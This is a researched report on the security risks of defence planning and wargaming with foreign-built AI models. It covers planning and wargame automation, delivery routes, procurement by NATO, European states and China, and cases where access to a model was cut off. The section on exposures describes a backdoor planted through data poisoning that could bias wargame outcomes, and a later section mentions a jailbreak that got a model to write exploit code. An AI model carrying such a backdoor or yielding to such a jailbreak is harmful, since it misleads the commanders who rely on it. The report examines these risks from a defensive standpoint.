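# Security Risks of Defence Planning and Wargaming with Foreign-Built AI Models

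## How AI is used in military planning and wargaming, and where a foreign-built model enters

Military planning turns a government's or senior commander's objective into orders that units can carry out. A commander's planning staff normally drafts several candidate plans, called courses of action, and compares them before the commander chooses one. The staff can compare them by playing them out in a wargame, a simulated conflict in which the players' decisions change what happens next. Armed forces and their laboratories have begun to try AI models for drafting plans, playing wargames and scoring the results. Few states train their own large models, so the model is often foreign-built, meaning that its developer, base model or training data is under another state's jurisdiction or influence. Where the model is used in the planning process and how it came to be used there determine what the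 foreign maker or its government could learn, alter or switch off.

### Wargames and who decides the outcome

Wargames let officers make mistakes before a war. *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a British defence ministry manual that calls them "safe-to-fail environments". The paper puts the cost of a typical analytical game for the US government at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars, which is one reason for wanting software players.

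Adjudication in a wargame means deciding the outcome of the players' moves, and methods differ in how much they leave to judgement. Thomas Spahr, Layton Mandle and Mike Stinchfield, writing in War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, describe how the rules of the Prussian game Kriegsspiel proved so burdensome that reformers replaced the charts and tables with an experienced umpire. *Thumb on the scale* (2026), a study of AI judges in wargames, describes the US Naval War College's "open" method, in which both teams sit together and the players themselves determine the result.

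*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) makes a distinction that matters more for automation, between quantitative and qualitative games. In quantitative games, players pick from a fixed list of moves and the rules determine the results. In qualitative games, players describe in words what they would do and a moderator works out what happens. Programmers have automated quantitative games for decades. The RAND Strategy Assessment System of the 1980s already had computer players that applied rules written by specialists. Qualitative games were hard to automate before language models because a computer player has to read and write prose.

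### Language models and older simulation software

A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce text, including plans and arguments. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, until it predicts well how a text continues. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. The prompt is the text a user gives the model, including instructions, documents and questions.

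Developers can adapt an existing model to a specific task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. In *IFPV*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) at Zhengzhou University in China fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on records of simulated air battles. Their version predicted the movements of units with an average position error of 0.18, compared with 6.05 for Qwen3-32B, an untuned Qwen model four times the size. They used LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional numbers alongside them. A model fine-tuned this way behaves differently but still contains all of the original developer's weights.

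Older simulation software works from rules that programmers write by hand. The simulator in the same study computes a weapon's chance of hitting its target as

p_eff = p_base × (α + β × (1 − d/R)), with α + β = 1,

where d is the distance to the target and R the weapon's maximum range. At zero distance the weapon keeps its full base probability, at the edge of its range it keeps only the fraction α, and beyond that it cannot hit at all. An officer who doubts this rule can read it, recompute it and change it. A language model's weights contain no such line for how readily it recommends an early counter-attack, say, and the same prompt may produce a different answer on the next run.

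Laboratories now combine language models with physics-based simulations. At the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL), a US research centre, an analyst ordinarily writes down how ships and aircraft should behave, codes this into a simulation framework called AFSIM and studies the output. Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* (2025) reports that a language model could take over the analyst's part, and that the team had a new scenario running in less than two weeks. In the product that followed, according to Johns Hopkins APL's *GenWar Sim*, players describe their moves in ordinary language and physics-based models determine the outcomes. This arrangement lets analysts inspect the combat calculations, but not how moves are chosen.

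### One planning cycle, step by step

Park, Shim and Kim (2026), in *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, design a system for the complete planning cycle. It analyses the mission, develops courses of action, tests them in a wargame and recommends one. Two of the three work for South Korea's defence ministry and its weapons development agency, and the paper draws heavily on published US Army doctrine. It reports no test results, so details of how each step behaves have to come from other teams' prototypes.

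The planning cycle begins when a language model reads the order from higher headquarters and extracts the stated tasks, their purpose and any implied tasks. For example, an order to seize an objective may imply securing the road to it. Other AI components assemble a map of terrain, weather and enemy forces. When nobody has seen an enemy unit, a model trained on the enemy's doctrine estimates its position. It might place artillery on the reverse slope of high ground, for example, because artillery usually sits there. By this point the system holds the commander's intentions, the state of friendly forces and a fair picture of what the intelligence service does and does not know.

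The next step is to draft courses of action. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes a drafting assistant built at the US Army Research Laboratory on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Its prompt contained the mission, a description of the terrain and its four bridges, a list of friendly and enemy units with their types and coordinates, and excerpts of doctrine on manoeuvre, attack and defence. Within seconds the model returned several courses of action, each with a name, a short description and a command for each unit. The officer could then correct them in plain language, and one standard correction in the tests required both friendly aviation units to engage the enemy's aviation directly. Because the doctrine was in the prompt, nobody had to alter the model's weights, and the same material could in principle be given to a different supplier's model.

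Huang and colleagues warn that a single model, asked for a whole plan, may produce one that reads coherently but can't be executed because it breaks limits on range, ammunition or timing. They divide the job among agents, each a model with its own role and task. One searches for routes, another estimates success, losses and time for each route, and a third assigns aircraft and timings. An ordinary rule-based checker then sends faulty plans back for repair.

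A wargame also needs someone or something to play the enemy. In COA-GPT, this was a script in a modified version of the video game StarCraft II, whose units moved to fixed positions and fired when an attacker came within range. Weller, Meltschack and Schwindling, in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Enhanced Wargaming in Multi-Domain Operations*, use a language model instead. Their prototype, from the German armed forces' planning office, is a ten-round game set in the Baltic states. The model plays the aggressor, choosing three action cards a round and giving its reasons, and also advises the human defender through a chat window. They found the aggressor's play simplistic and too inclined to military action, though they acknowledge that their game design may have encouraged this. APL's tabletop platform likewise has agents that play advisers and adversary leaders. It runs on commercial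 language models, and Johns Hopkins APL (2025) envisages running hundreds of games within days.

A simulation, a language model, people or some mixture can adjudicate a wargame. In the Army War College's Taiwan game, the faculty decided the outcome of large battles and a language model filled in approximate losses, such as about 70% of two amphibious brigades in a failed southern landing. The model also compared the two sides' plans and recommended outcomes. The faculty gave it no criteria for this in the first trial, so it chose its own: risk against decisiveness, the combination of land, sea, air and other domains, and the handling of allies. The authors thought these were close to their curriculum. People reviewed and corrected the model's reports before the students received them. An AI judge may also have less information than a human umpire would. The judges in *Thumb on the scale*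 were given the scenario, the submitted move, each side's resources and their own earlier rulings, but not the whole state of the game.

Last, the staff compares results. Park and colleagues would set out each plan's probability of success, expected losses and reliability, and leave the decision to the commander. Huang and colleagues compute a single score:

plan quality = λ₁ × success rate − λ₂ × cost − λ₃ × deviation.

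The success rate is the share of simulated runs in which the plan destroys its target. Cost combines lost aircraft and spent ammunition, and deviation measures how far units strayed from their planned routes. The three λ values set the weight of each term.

In the easier of two scenarios in one of their experiments, plans from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max-Thinking succeeded in 66.67% of runs when GLM-5, a general-purpose model from another Chinese developer, played the defence. Against the fine-tuned opponent, the same plans succeeded in 4%. The GLM-5 figures deserve caution because they are all multiples of one third, which would fit as few as three runs per setting. Even so, whoever supplies the opponent can make a plan look strong or weak without changing the plan, and if the effect is larger for one plan than for another, their ranking can change.

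### Four ways a foreign model arrives

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and staff reach it over a network. They have query-only access, which means they can only send the model questions and read its answers. COA-GPT worked this way. Teams in the Army War College game also used hosted models, switching to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok after a government-provided tool kept freezing and losing information. They often relied on instructors' own paid subscriptions. Working from Finland, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) studied Microsoft's cloud services in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*. They found ready-made components for many military uses, along with severe concern about access and operations security.

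The supplier can instead install and run the model on the customer's premises. Prompts need not leave the building, but the supplier's staff or software maintain the system, and the supplier may keep control of the weights. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026), a conceptual paper, describes US developers that have worked with cloud and defence firms since 2024 to deliver models inside classified or tightly controlled government environments.

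A ministry can also use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, usually without access to the training data. It can keep the model behind an air gap, on a computer system physically separated from outside networks. Hogan and Brennen's wargaming program, Snow Globe, comes from a US laboratory and can run on a model derived from one by the French company Mistral AI. The derived model fits on a gaming laptop, and Hogan and Brennen call running models locally crucial where users cannot share information externally. The German team also tried Mistral, Llama from the US company Meta and Falcon from Abu Dhabi on local hardware, but found hosted ChatGPT more capable. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, mentions a preference for open, auditable models on national infrastructure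 over external services.

The easiest route to overlook is a domestic product that contains a foreign base model or foreign training data. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) notes that MilChat, an offline assistant for information on enemy equipment, is a fine-tuned version of Alibaba's Qwen-7B-Chat. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists Defense Llama, which the US company Scale AI fine-tuned from Meta's Llama 3 for tasks that include drafting courses of action. A non-US firm that built on Defense Llama would face the same problem. A model can also have several contributors. Mistral AI trained the foundation of Snow Globe's laptop model, and others then fine-tuned it on a public dataset and converted it to a compact format. The label on a finished product usually names only one contributor, but a provenance record, a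 verifiable account of where a model, its data and its software came from and who changed them, would name them all.

The risks also depend on who builds the model. A rival state has reason to read a defence plan and to make it worse. An ally rarely wants the plan to fail, but may want to know what is in it, or to discourage a plan that could draw it into a war. A private company is subject to the law of its home state, whether rival or ally, which may require it to hand over data or drop a customer. It also sets its own usage rules. Such rules had a mild effect on the German team, which chose GPT-3.5 Turbo over the newer GPT-4 partly because the older model had fewer restrictions on military questions.

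### The island example

Suppose a ministry must choose among three plans for defending an island against invasion. The garrison plan puts troops and missiles on the island before a crisis begins. The counter-landing plan keeps a mobile force on the mainland and sends it to attack any invaders who land. The sea-denial plan uses mines, submarines and drones to stop the invasion fleet before it reaches the island.

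The ministry's staff uses a foreign-built model to work out the details of each plan, play the invader and write up the results, while its own simulation software computes the combat. Each game follows the timetable of the War College exercise: six months of mounting crisis, two one-month turns around the invasion, then two turns that together cover 72 hours of fighting. The supplier may be in a rival or an allied country, and the model may reach the ministry by any of the four routes.

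The staff plays each plan a hundred times because a single game proves little. Hogan and Brennen ran a fictional border crisis 20 times for each combination of leaders. Armed conflict broke out in 1 run with two dovish leaders, in 4 with one dove and one hawk, and in 14 with two hawks, so a single run could have ended in peace or war under any of the three combinations. The doves and hawks differed only in a one-sentence description in the prompt. Hogan and Brennen warn against taking the raw frequencies too seriously, but the result is still uncomfortable for the ministry because it shows that a small change in the invader's instructions could shift the results of a hundred games.

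### Four exposures

Disclosure occurs when an outsider learns plans, assumptions or data from the use of the model. In the island case, the supplier might see missile stocks in the prompts or notice which plan the staff keeps returning to. Fictional scenarios can also carry this risk. Spahr and his co-authors worried in War Room that their unclassified student game could reveal sensitive patterns in how Americans think about a war.

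Planted behaviour means that someone has deliberately made the model act wrongly. If the model does so only when it meets a particular cue, the behaviour is called a backdoor, and the cue could be as ordinary as the island's name. One way to plant behaviour is data poisoning, which means placing material in a model's training data to change how it acts. A model with a backdoor might play a timid invader whenever it faced the garrison plan, so that plan would win more often than it should.

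The model might make the invader just as timid by accident, through unplanned bias. This means that it leans towards certain countries or actions though nobody intended it to for this use. Weller and colleagues ask whether some models carry a Western or an Eastern outlook that affects how well they represent an opponent, and they leave the question open. The damage to the ministry's ranking is the same whether the cause is sabotage or unbalanced training text, and staff cannot tell which it was from the ranking alone.

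A ministry loses access when a supplier or its government restricts, degrades or ends use of the model. The ministry might finish its games on two plans and then be unable to run the third. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a study of export controls on advanced AI, argues that governments should enter the risk of revocation in their national risk registers. Access can also be lost without hostile intent because, as Wei and Shu point out, an ordinary update can change which requests a model will accept.

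The security risks a ministry faces depend mostly on who holds the model's weights and where the prompts go. The entries below follow from these two factors and assume that the ministry's own network is secure.

| Delivery route | Disclosure | Planted behaviour | Unplanned bias | Loss of access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted by the supplier | Open: the supplier receives every prompt | Open, and the supplier can change the model at any time | Open | Open, with immediate effect |
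| Run by the supplier on the customer's premises | Narrower: maintenance staff, logs and updates | Open, including through updates | Open | Partly open: licences, repairs and updates can end |
| Open weights run locally | Closed towards the supplier behind an air gap | Open, but fixed when the ministry downloads the model | Open | Mostly closed: the copy keeps running, but new versions may not come |
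| Domestic product on a foreign base or foreign data | Depends on where the product runs | Open, through the base model or the data | Open | Depends on whether the vendor holds the weights |

Hosting a model on-premises considerably reduces the risks in the first and last columns. It hardly changes those in the middle two, because they come from the model's weights, which are the same wherever it runs.

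### Kinds of evidence

Research on these exposures draws on public records of purchases and policies, reports of cases in which access ended, simulated crises, mathematical proofs about what a model can hide, laboratory experiments, tests of released models and trials of auditing methods. Very little of it comes from real operational planning. Park and colleagues attribute the shortage of public evaluations of complete systems to security requirements and companies' proprietary interests. Even insiders have poor access. CSIS cites a 2023 finding by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, that there are barriers to obtaining wargame data and that information on upcoming games is not shared. Tools can also drop out of view as they mature. APL is adapting GenWar and a second wargaming system to classified networks and highly sensitive data about US adversaries, according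 to the trade publication NextGen Defense. The systems that outsiders can examine are therefore mostly prototypes and classroom games, and few people outside an armed force can judge how closely these resemble its real planning tools.

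## Which armed forces use whose models: the public record

Armed forces publish more about the AI systems they buy than about how their planners use them. The public record consists mainly of tenders, contracts, official statements, patents and research papers, which differ in what they can prove. A tender, or published request for bids, shows that an armed force wants a product. A contract shows that it has agreed to pay for one, and a patent application describes an invention that may never be built. Official statements are the best evidence that a system is in service, although the people who issue them usually want the project to look successful.

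### American commands on American systems

In the United States, the supplier and the user are subject to the same government. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead a planning prototype called Thunderforge. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, Scale AI supplies the agents, the defence company Anduril supplies its Lattice software platform, and Microsoft supplies language model technology. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* adds that some of the language models come from Scale AI. The first users were to be Indo-Pacific Command and European Command, the headquarters that would direct US forces in a war with China or Russia.

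Thunderforge is meant to cover most of the planning cycle. The US military wanted software that could summarise large volumes of information, draft operations plans and orders, wargame courses of action automatically and compare their risks. DIU and Scale AI told Breaking Defense that the system would handle several levels of classified information, but they did not disclose its cost.

There is less evidence of actual use. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025), Bob Stephenson, a senior official at Indo-Pacific Command, said that the command would use Thunderforge in the second half of Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff play against a simulated enemy. The command had already run one exercise with online AI tools, and Stephenson wanted to combine those with Thunderforge's simulations and its assessment of courses of action. His remarks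 show that the command planned to use the prototype, but not how well it worked.

Even this American project may not be wholly American. Scale AI and DIU also mentioned "global" subcontractors whom they had not yet named.

The U.S. Air Force first used its wargaming system, WarMatrix, in a complete two-week wargame in Virginia that ended on 27 March 2026 and had more than 150 participants. The Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* credits the Department of the Air Force with building the system and names no model supplier. Participants completed more than six moves, each covering 24 hours of game time. Physics-based models informed the outcomes, and the Air Force says that human judgement remained central to adjudication. It describes the event both as the start of "operational application" and as an "initial operating concept test", so a cautious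 reading is that this was a first trial in a real wargame.

Allied planners took part in that game, and for them WarMatrix was a foreign system. The software captured players' decisions and the evidence behind them, and the Air Force kept a large dataset for later analysis. An ally can therefore leave a record of its reasoning on an American system without buying any American software.

### NATO, Britain and Poland buy from Palantir

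Most of the publicly documented allied dependence comes from purchases, and the largest supplier is Palantir, a US data analysis and defence software company. Its Maven Smart System gathers military data from many sources and applies AI to it. According to Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025), NATO's version lets staff quickly look up anything from a friendly unit's supplies to targeting data on an opponent. Previously, they might have spent days searching incompatible databases.

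*NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), a statement by NATO's communications agency, NCIA, dates the purchase of the system to 25 March 2025. The customer was Allied Command Operations, which plans and runs NATO's military operations. A representative of SHAPE, its headquarters in Belgium, told the defence publication Janes that the allies had agreed to buy from Palantir without competing bids. The purchase took six months, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

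Staff began training in August 2025 and used Maven later that year in the exercise Steadfast Duel. NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* called this a crucial step towards full capability. In March 2026 Vice Admiral James Morley, deputy commander of NATO's joint command in Norfolk, Virginia, told Janes that SHAPE and the command at Brunssum in the Netherlands already had the system, and that his own headquarters would get it that spring. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," he said.

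Three months later, on 22 June, Maven reached full technical operational capability (NATO Joint Warfare Centre, *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves Full Technical Operational Capability*, 2026). It was also accredited for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, the US Army officer who directs NATO's Maven task force, said that this allowed its use "for everything, including exercises, missions and activities" (Rozouvan, *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*). Only one of NATO's 32 members is the United States, so Maven is the clearest case on record of a fielded system that is foreign to most of its users. Full capability means that the software met the command's requirements and that staff may use it, though they may not have got far beyond the foothills Morley described.

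Britain buys directly from Palantir. CNA's *Europe hunts for Palantir alternatives as militaries seek to limit US dependence*, a Reuters report from November 2026, mentions a three-year agreement that the defence ministry signed with the company in 2025. Computer Weekly's *SIT Committee urges Palantir exit in push to end US cloud grip* reports that a parliamentary committee demanded the government explain why it gave Palantir a £240m defence contract without competition. These are probably the same deal, though neither article links them. The articles also don't show that British planners use Palantir's software to draft or test plans.

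Poland signed a five-year contract for Maven, worth about $300 million, on 27 November 2026. The system is meant to support military decision-making, according to Adamowski (2026) in *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI*, and Fakti.bg's *Poland signs $300 million deal with Palantir* reports that it will offer commanders possible courses of action. It will run under the name Saturn on classified and unclassified networks. TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal* reports that every branch of the armed forces will have access and that the contract followed three years of tests, talks and exercises.

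Poland's terms with Palantir are the most detailed made public for a foreign system running on the customer's premises. Defence minister Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz says that the keys, servers and information will remain exclusively with the Polish armed forces, and his ministry says that Palantir will have no remote access. If the contract delivers this, it removes the supplier's most direct way to read Polish plans. The assurances cover the data but do not specify who will write and inspect the software updates, or whose language model will propose the courses of action.

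### Which language model runs inside Maven

Maven is mainly a data platform, and a language model is one component on top of it. The platform and the model can come from different companies, and they create different exposures. The platform determines which information about plans and stocks the system can access, while the language model determines how the system interprets that information.

NATO's version includes language models, which upgrades added in 2025, according to a Breaking Defense report citing a NATO release. The same design lets customers add analytical tools from companies other than Palantir. In a 2026 speech in Brussels, covered in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director*, David spoke of both "frontier models", the most capable available, and older statistical methods.

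Palantir holds the contract to supply the platform for NATO's Maven, but the public accounts do not identify the developer of any language model inside it. The developer could be one American company, several, or a mixture that changes over time. An ally that wanted to test the language model for bias would first have to find out which model was in use, and because of the platform's open design, it would have to ask again after each major upgrade.

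### Germany, France and the Netherlands look for substitutes

In April 2026 Vice Admiral Thomas Daum, chief of the German military's cyber command, ruled out buying Maven for the time being. *German military evaluating 30 AI tools for introduction from 2027* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, attributes the wider European resistance to worries about dependence on the United States and control of data, at a time when President Trump had repeatedly threatened to leave NATO. It quotes no reason from Daum himself, so it is unclear whether he shared these worries.

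By September his command was evaluating 30 tools. Most were German, and the few foreign candidates included the French company ChapsVision. Daum hoped for a prototype in the second quarter of 2027 and full implementation in 2028. By November the military had cut the list to a handful of products, none of them from Palantir, a person familiar with the matter told Reuters in the report carried by CNA. The person said none would match Palantir's capabilities, but they should achieve about 80% of what was needed within a year.

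The 80% figure is a share of Germany's own requirement, not of Maven's capabilities, and it is one anonymous person's estimate. How much the missing fifth matters depends on which functions it includes. A shortfall in logistics reports would be a nuisance, but if the platform could not compare courses of action, planners would look for another tool, quite possibly a foreign one.

Even if a German ministry chooses a German platform over an American one, its planners could still send their questions to an American language model. The planning office's Baltic wargame prototype, for example, ran on hosted ChatGPT.

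France is further along with Arcadia, an AI-powered command system. *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (Ruitenberg, 2026) lists Mistral AI, a French language model company, as a partner in the system, along with Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus. General Patrick Justel, deputy chief of the French Army staff, called Arcadia "our response to Maven". The army had already tried it in the exercises Dacian Fall in Romania and Orion 26 in France, and planned to connect it with allied systems at a NATO exercise in Poland in June 2026. France's procurement agency intended to award at least some contracts by the end of the year and to have a version ready for the field by mid-2027. Arcadia is at about the stage NATO's Maven had reached in late 2025.

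The French Army also has its own language model for staff officers, called Berthier. The army may have trained it from scratch or adapted it from existing weights. If it adapted existing weights, their origin would also matter.

*France and Germany pledge to build a European rival* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron and Friedrich Merz signed a declaration in July 2026 on a "European sovereign digital backbone" for defence, with Arcadia as the starting point. Stanciuc describes a pledge to develop an alternative to Palantir, while Fakti.bg describes an agreement to explore one. Germany was still weighing its own shortlist four months later, which fits Fakti.bg's account better.

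The Dutch armed forces use some Palantir software and announced in late October 2026 that they wanted a European alternative by 2028, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim*, a Romanian report that draws on Politico. Procurement minister Derk Boswijk expects to need a combination of Dutch and other European suppliers. He told Reuters that Europe had plenty of knowledge about AI and decision-making but that it was "very fragmented". Spain's defence authorities also use Palantir software, but the government has told partly state-owned companies to exclude Palantir from future procurement, according to ERR's *Euroopa otsib viise Palantiri-sõltuvusest vabanemiseks*, an Estonian summary of a Politico article.

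### The case for staying with the American system

Supporters' first argument for Maven is its maturity. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander, told Reuters that he had not yet found anything else that could combine such diverse data so flexibly. Ukraine has used Maven widely against Russia. Another NATO official, in the article ERR summarises, said he considered Maven's chain of functions unmatched: it processes satellite images, helps identify a target, recommends a weapon, calculates the ammunition and files the order to replace it. With a European product that performs some of these steps, staff still have to transfer data between them by hand.

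Some of these witnesses have an obvious tie to the product. Grynkewich is a US general, and Palantir's own executives make the same argument about battlefield experience. But Admiral Pierre Vandier, the French head of NATO's transformation command, also says the alliance has no serious alternative, and his opinion is harder to dismiss because France is building the main competitor. Polish minister Kosiniak-Kamysz says he would have chosen a Polish supplier if one had comparable technology. His ministry is developing two systems, AIRON and NEFRYT, that could eventually replace Palantir's tools, so the contract looks partly like a stopgap.

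The other argument concerns working with allies, who need some way to exchange data when they use different platforms. "We always fight in alliances," said Germany's army chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding. NATO's standards for this are called Federated Mission Networking. Justel claimed in June 2026 that Arcadia was designed to meet them and that Maven had not incorporated them. Palantir replied that Maven complied with the standards' principles and that the company was working towards official certification. David told Ruitenberg that Maven already connected with more than ten NATO systems. Neither side could settle the matter at that point, because Palantir had no final certificate and Justel had said only what Arcadia was designed to do.

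Common standards would also weaken the case for a single platform, because allies could exchange data without all buying Maven. SHAPE spokesman Martin O'Donnell told Ruitenberg that nations are free to choose their own systems. A system's maturity and interoperability would not help a country that lost access to it, though Palantir says in the report carried by CNA that NATO's version has no "kill switch".

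### China: from Meta's Llama to DeepSeek

Chinese military researchers began by building on American models. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) describes how researchers at China's Academy of Military Sciences adapted Meta's Llama 13B to make ChatBIT. They designed it for military questions and for open-source intelligence, which is drawn from publicly available material. Llama's licence forbade military use, but Cheung calls such terms "paper tigers" because nobody could enforce them.

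The tests of ChatBIT were modest and did not involve drafting or comparing plans. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, on standard measures of translation and summary quality, and correctly answered a question about the US Army Research Laboratory where Vicuna failed. According to Cheung, the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for military question-answering and operational support. But Haver (2025) notes in *Artificial Eyes* that the same researchers thought current language models too prone to invent facts for direct use in open-source intelligence.

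Other Llama projects came closer to wargaming. Researchers at an institute of Norinco, a state-owned arms company, explored using Llama 2 to control simulated forces in training exercises. A team from the state aircraft manufacturer AVIC had Llama 2 choose settings for jamming enemy radar in a simulation, and reported reward scores about 25–31% higher. Neither paper shows that a Chinese military unit uses its system.

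Haver's report for the security company Recorded Future draws on military media, papers, patents and procurement records. Haver concludes that China's armed forces and defence industry "very likely" built intelligence tools on a mix of foreign and domestic models. The foreign ones came from Meta, OpenAI and the BigScience research project, among others, and the domestic ones from developers including DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. Some of the evidence is thin. One military university, for instance, put OpenAI's logo in the diagrams of a patent application, but Haver could not tell whether the invention used any OpenAI tool.

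Researchers at a Chinese police university have also warned that ChatGPT, an American product trained largely on English text, could carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work. Weller and colleagues raised the same issue from the other side, about models playing an opponent.

In 2025 China's armed forces turned to DeepSeek. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of military procurement documents over six months in which buyers explicitly asked for tools based on its models. That is a small number for a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. A Reuters investigation carried by The Jerusalem Post found a dozen tenders that year indicating use of DeepSeek and only one mentioning Alibaba's Qwen. Both accounts connect the preference to "algorithmic sovereignty", the aim of relying less on Western technology.

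The change of model has not ended the use of American hardware. Over two years, Reuters found 35 patent applications in which academics at military-linked universities referred to using Nvidia's A100 chips, and 15 from the same institutions that cited Huawei's Ascend chips. Some Chinese experts are also dissatisfied with a domestic model. The Jamestown Foundation cites military researchers who found that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. It also cites evaluations that relied on small samples.

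Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said in May 2025 that a DeepSeek-powered system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. A planning team working for 48 hours would have about 17 seconds per scenario, each with its own terrain and forces. That is too little time to weigh a course of action properly, so the comparison probably concerns a much shallower task than planning.

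### What the public record cannot show

The largest gap in the public record is classified use. How far China has deployed its military AI is a state secret, and Reuters could not establish whether all the products in the documents it reviewed had been built. NATO announces when a system enters service, while evidence about China comes mostly from tenders, patents and papers. This difference in sources does not show that NATO's planners use AI more than China's do.

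The public record often omits the base model inside a product as well. A Chinese tender that specifies DeepSeek identifies the model, while the public accounts of Maven and WarMatrix do not. But the winning contractor may fine-tune the model or combine it with others, and the tender won't show that.

Public documents contain the least information about how far planners rely on the systems they have. Poland's contract will give every service branch access to Maven, but an officer with access might use it only to look up fuel stocks and write the plan without it. In the island example, an outsider could learn from the ministry's contract who supplied the software, but not whether the staff had ever typed the garrison plan into it or whether the commander had considered its answer.

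## Cases in which a supplier or its government cut off access

Loss of access is the easiest of the four exposures to document, because users notice it and complain. In several cases from 2025 and 2026, an American company or the US government restricted a digital service that armed forces or the public depended on. None of the published accounts describes a planning staff losing its model partway through a plan, so the cases are better evidence of who can withdraw a service, and how fast, than of the damage to planning.

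### The export-control directive of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the US company Anthropic released two versions of its newest language model. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against misuse, while Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the US government directed the company to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered its own foreign employees, and the company had to disable both models for all customers to comply.

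*U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that administers export controls, issued the order. Export controls can require a licence to send technology abroad. US rules also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as a "deemed export", so the order could apply to a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a ministry in Paris. National Law Review (2026) calls this the first known use of these powers against a particular frontier AI model.

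Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Americans also lost access to the models because the order took effect immediately and the company could not reliably check nationality in real time. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds that many customers shared the same cloud service, which made it impractical to block only some of them. A foreign defence ministry would have been easier to block, since nearly everyone who works there is a foreign national.

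The government's concern was a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic replied that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all the models it tested could produce the same exploit. This account comes from Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake in the dispute. Whichever side was right, customers had no say and lost access the same evening.

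American institutions got access back first. On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a selected group. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the group at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to restore Mythos 5 to its other domestic and foreign partners.

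The model came back slightly different. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and said that it blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flagged harmless coding requests more often, and Claude Opus 4.8, an older model, answered the requests it blocked. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick described the two weeks of work as ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A foreign customer might reasonably conclude that its supplier was now closer to Washington, and Bove notes that the government could still turn the models off again.

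The directive had no known connection with military planning, and its effect on a planning staff might have been small. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so a staff that typed its questions into Fable 5 could have switched to Opus 4.8 within minutes. Software that calls the model automatically is harder to switch. National Law Review advised companies to look for internal tools that used the suspended models indirectly, and to check which model their systems would switch to instead.

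The UK AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, but Britain was not exempt from an order that covered "any foreign national". In July the House of Commons science, innovation and technology committee warned that British scientists could lose key technologies "at a whim", according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026). The MPs urged ministers to explain how Britain would become less dependent on foreign companies and governments for important AI systems. Their warning was about research in AI, space and quantum computing, and a select committee cannot make policy.

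The directive's influence on allied governments is harder to trace. By November, European defence ministries wanted to limit their dependence on American technology, according to a Reuters report in Military Times. But in April Germany had already ruled out buying Maven for the time being, so the June directive cannot have been the origin of that desire.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

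In an earlier dispute, the customer was the supplier's own government. The US Department of Defense wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to two, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. After negotiations broke down, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk. He issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March 2026, under a 2018 law on supply chain security in federal purchasing.

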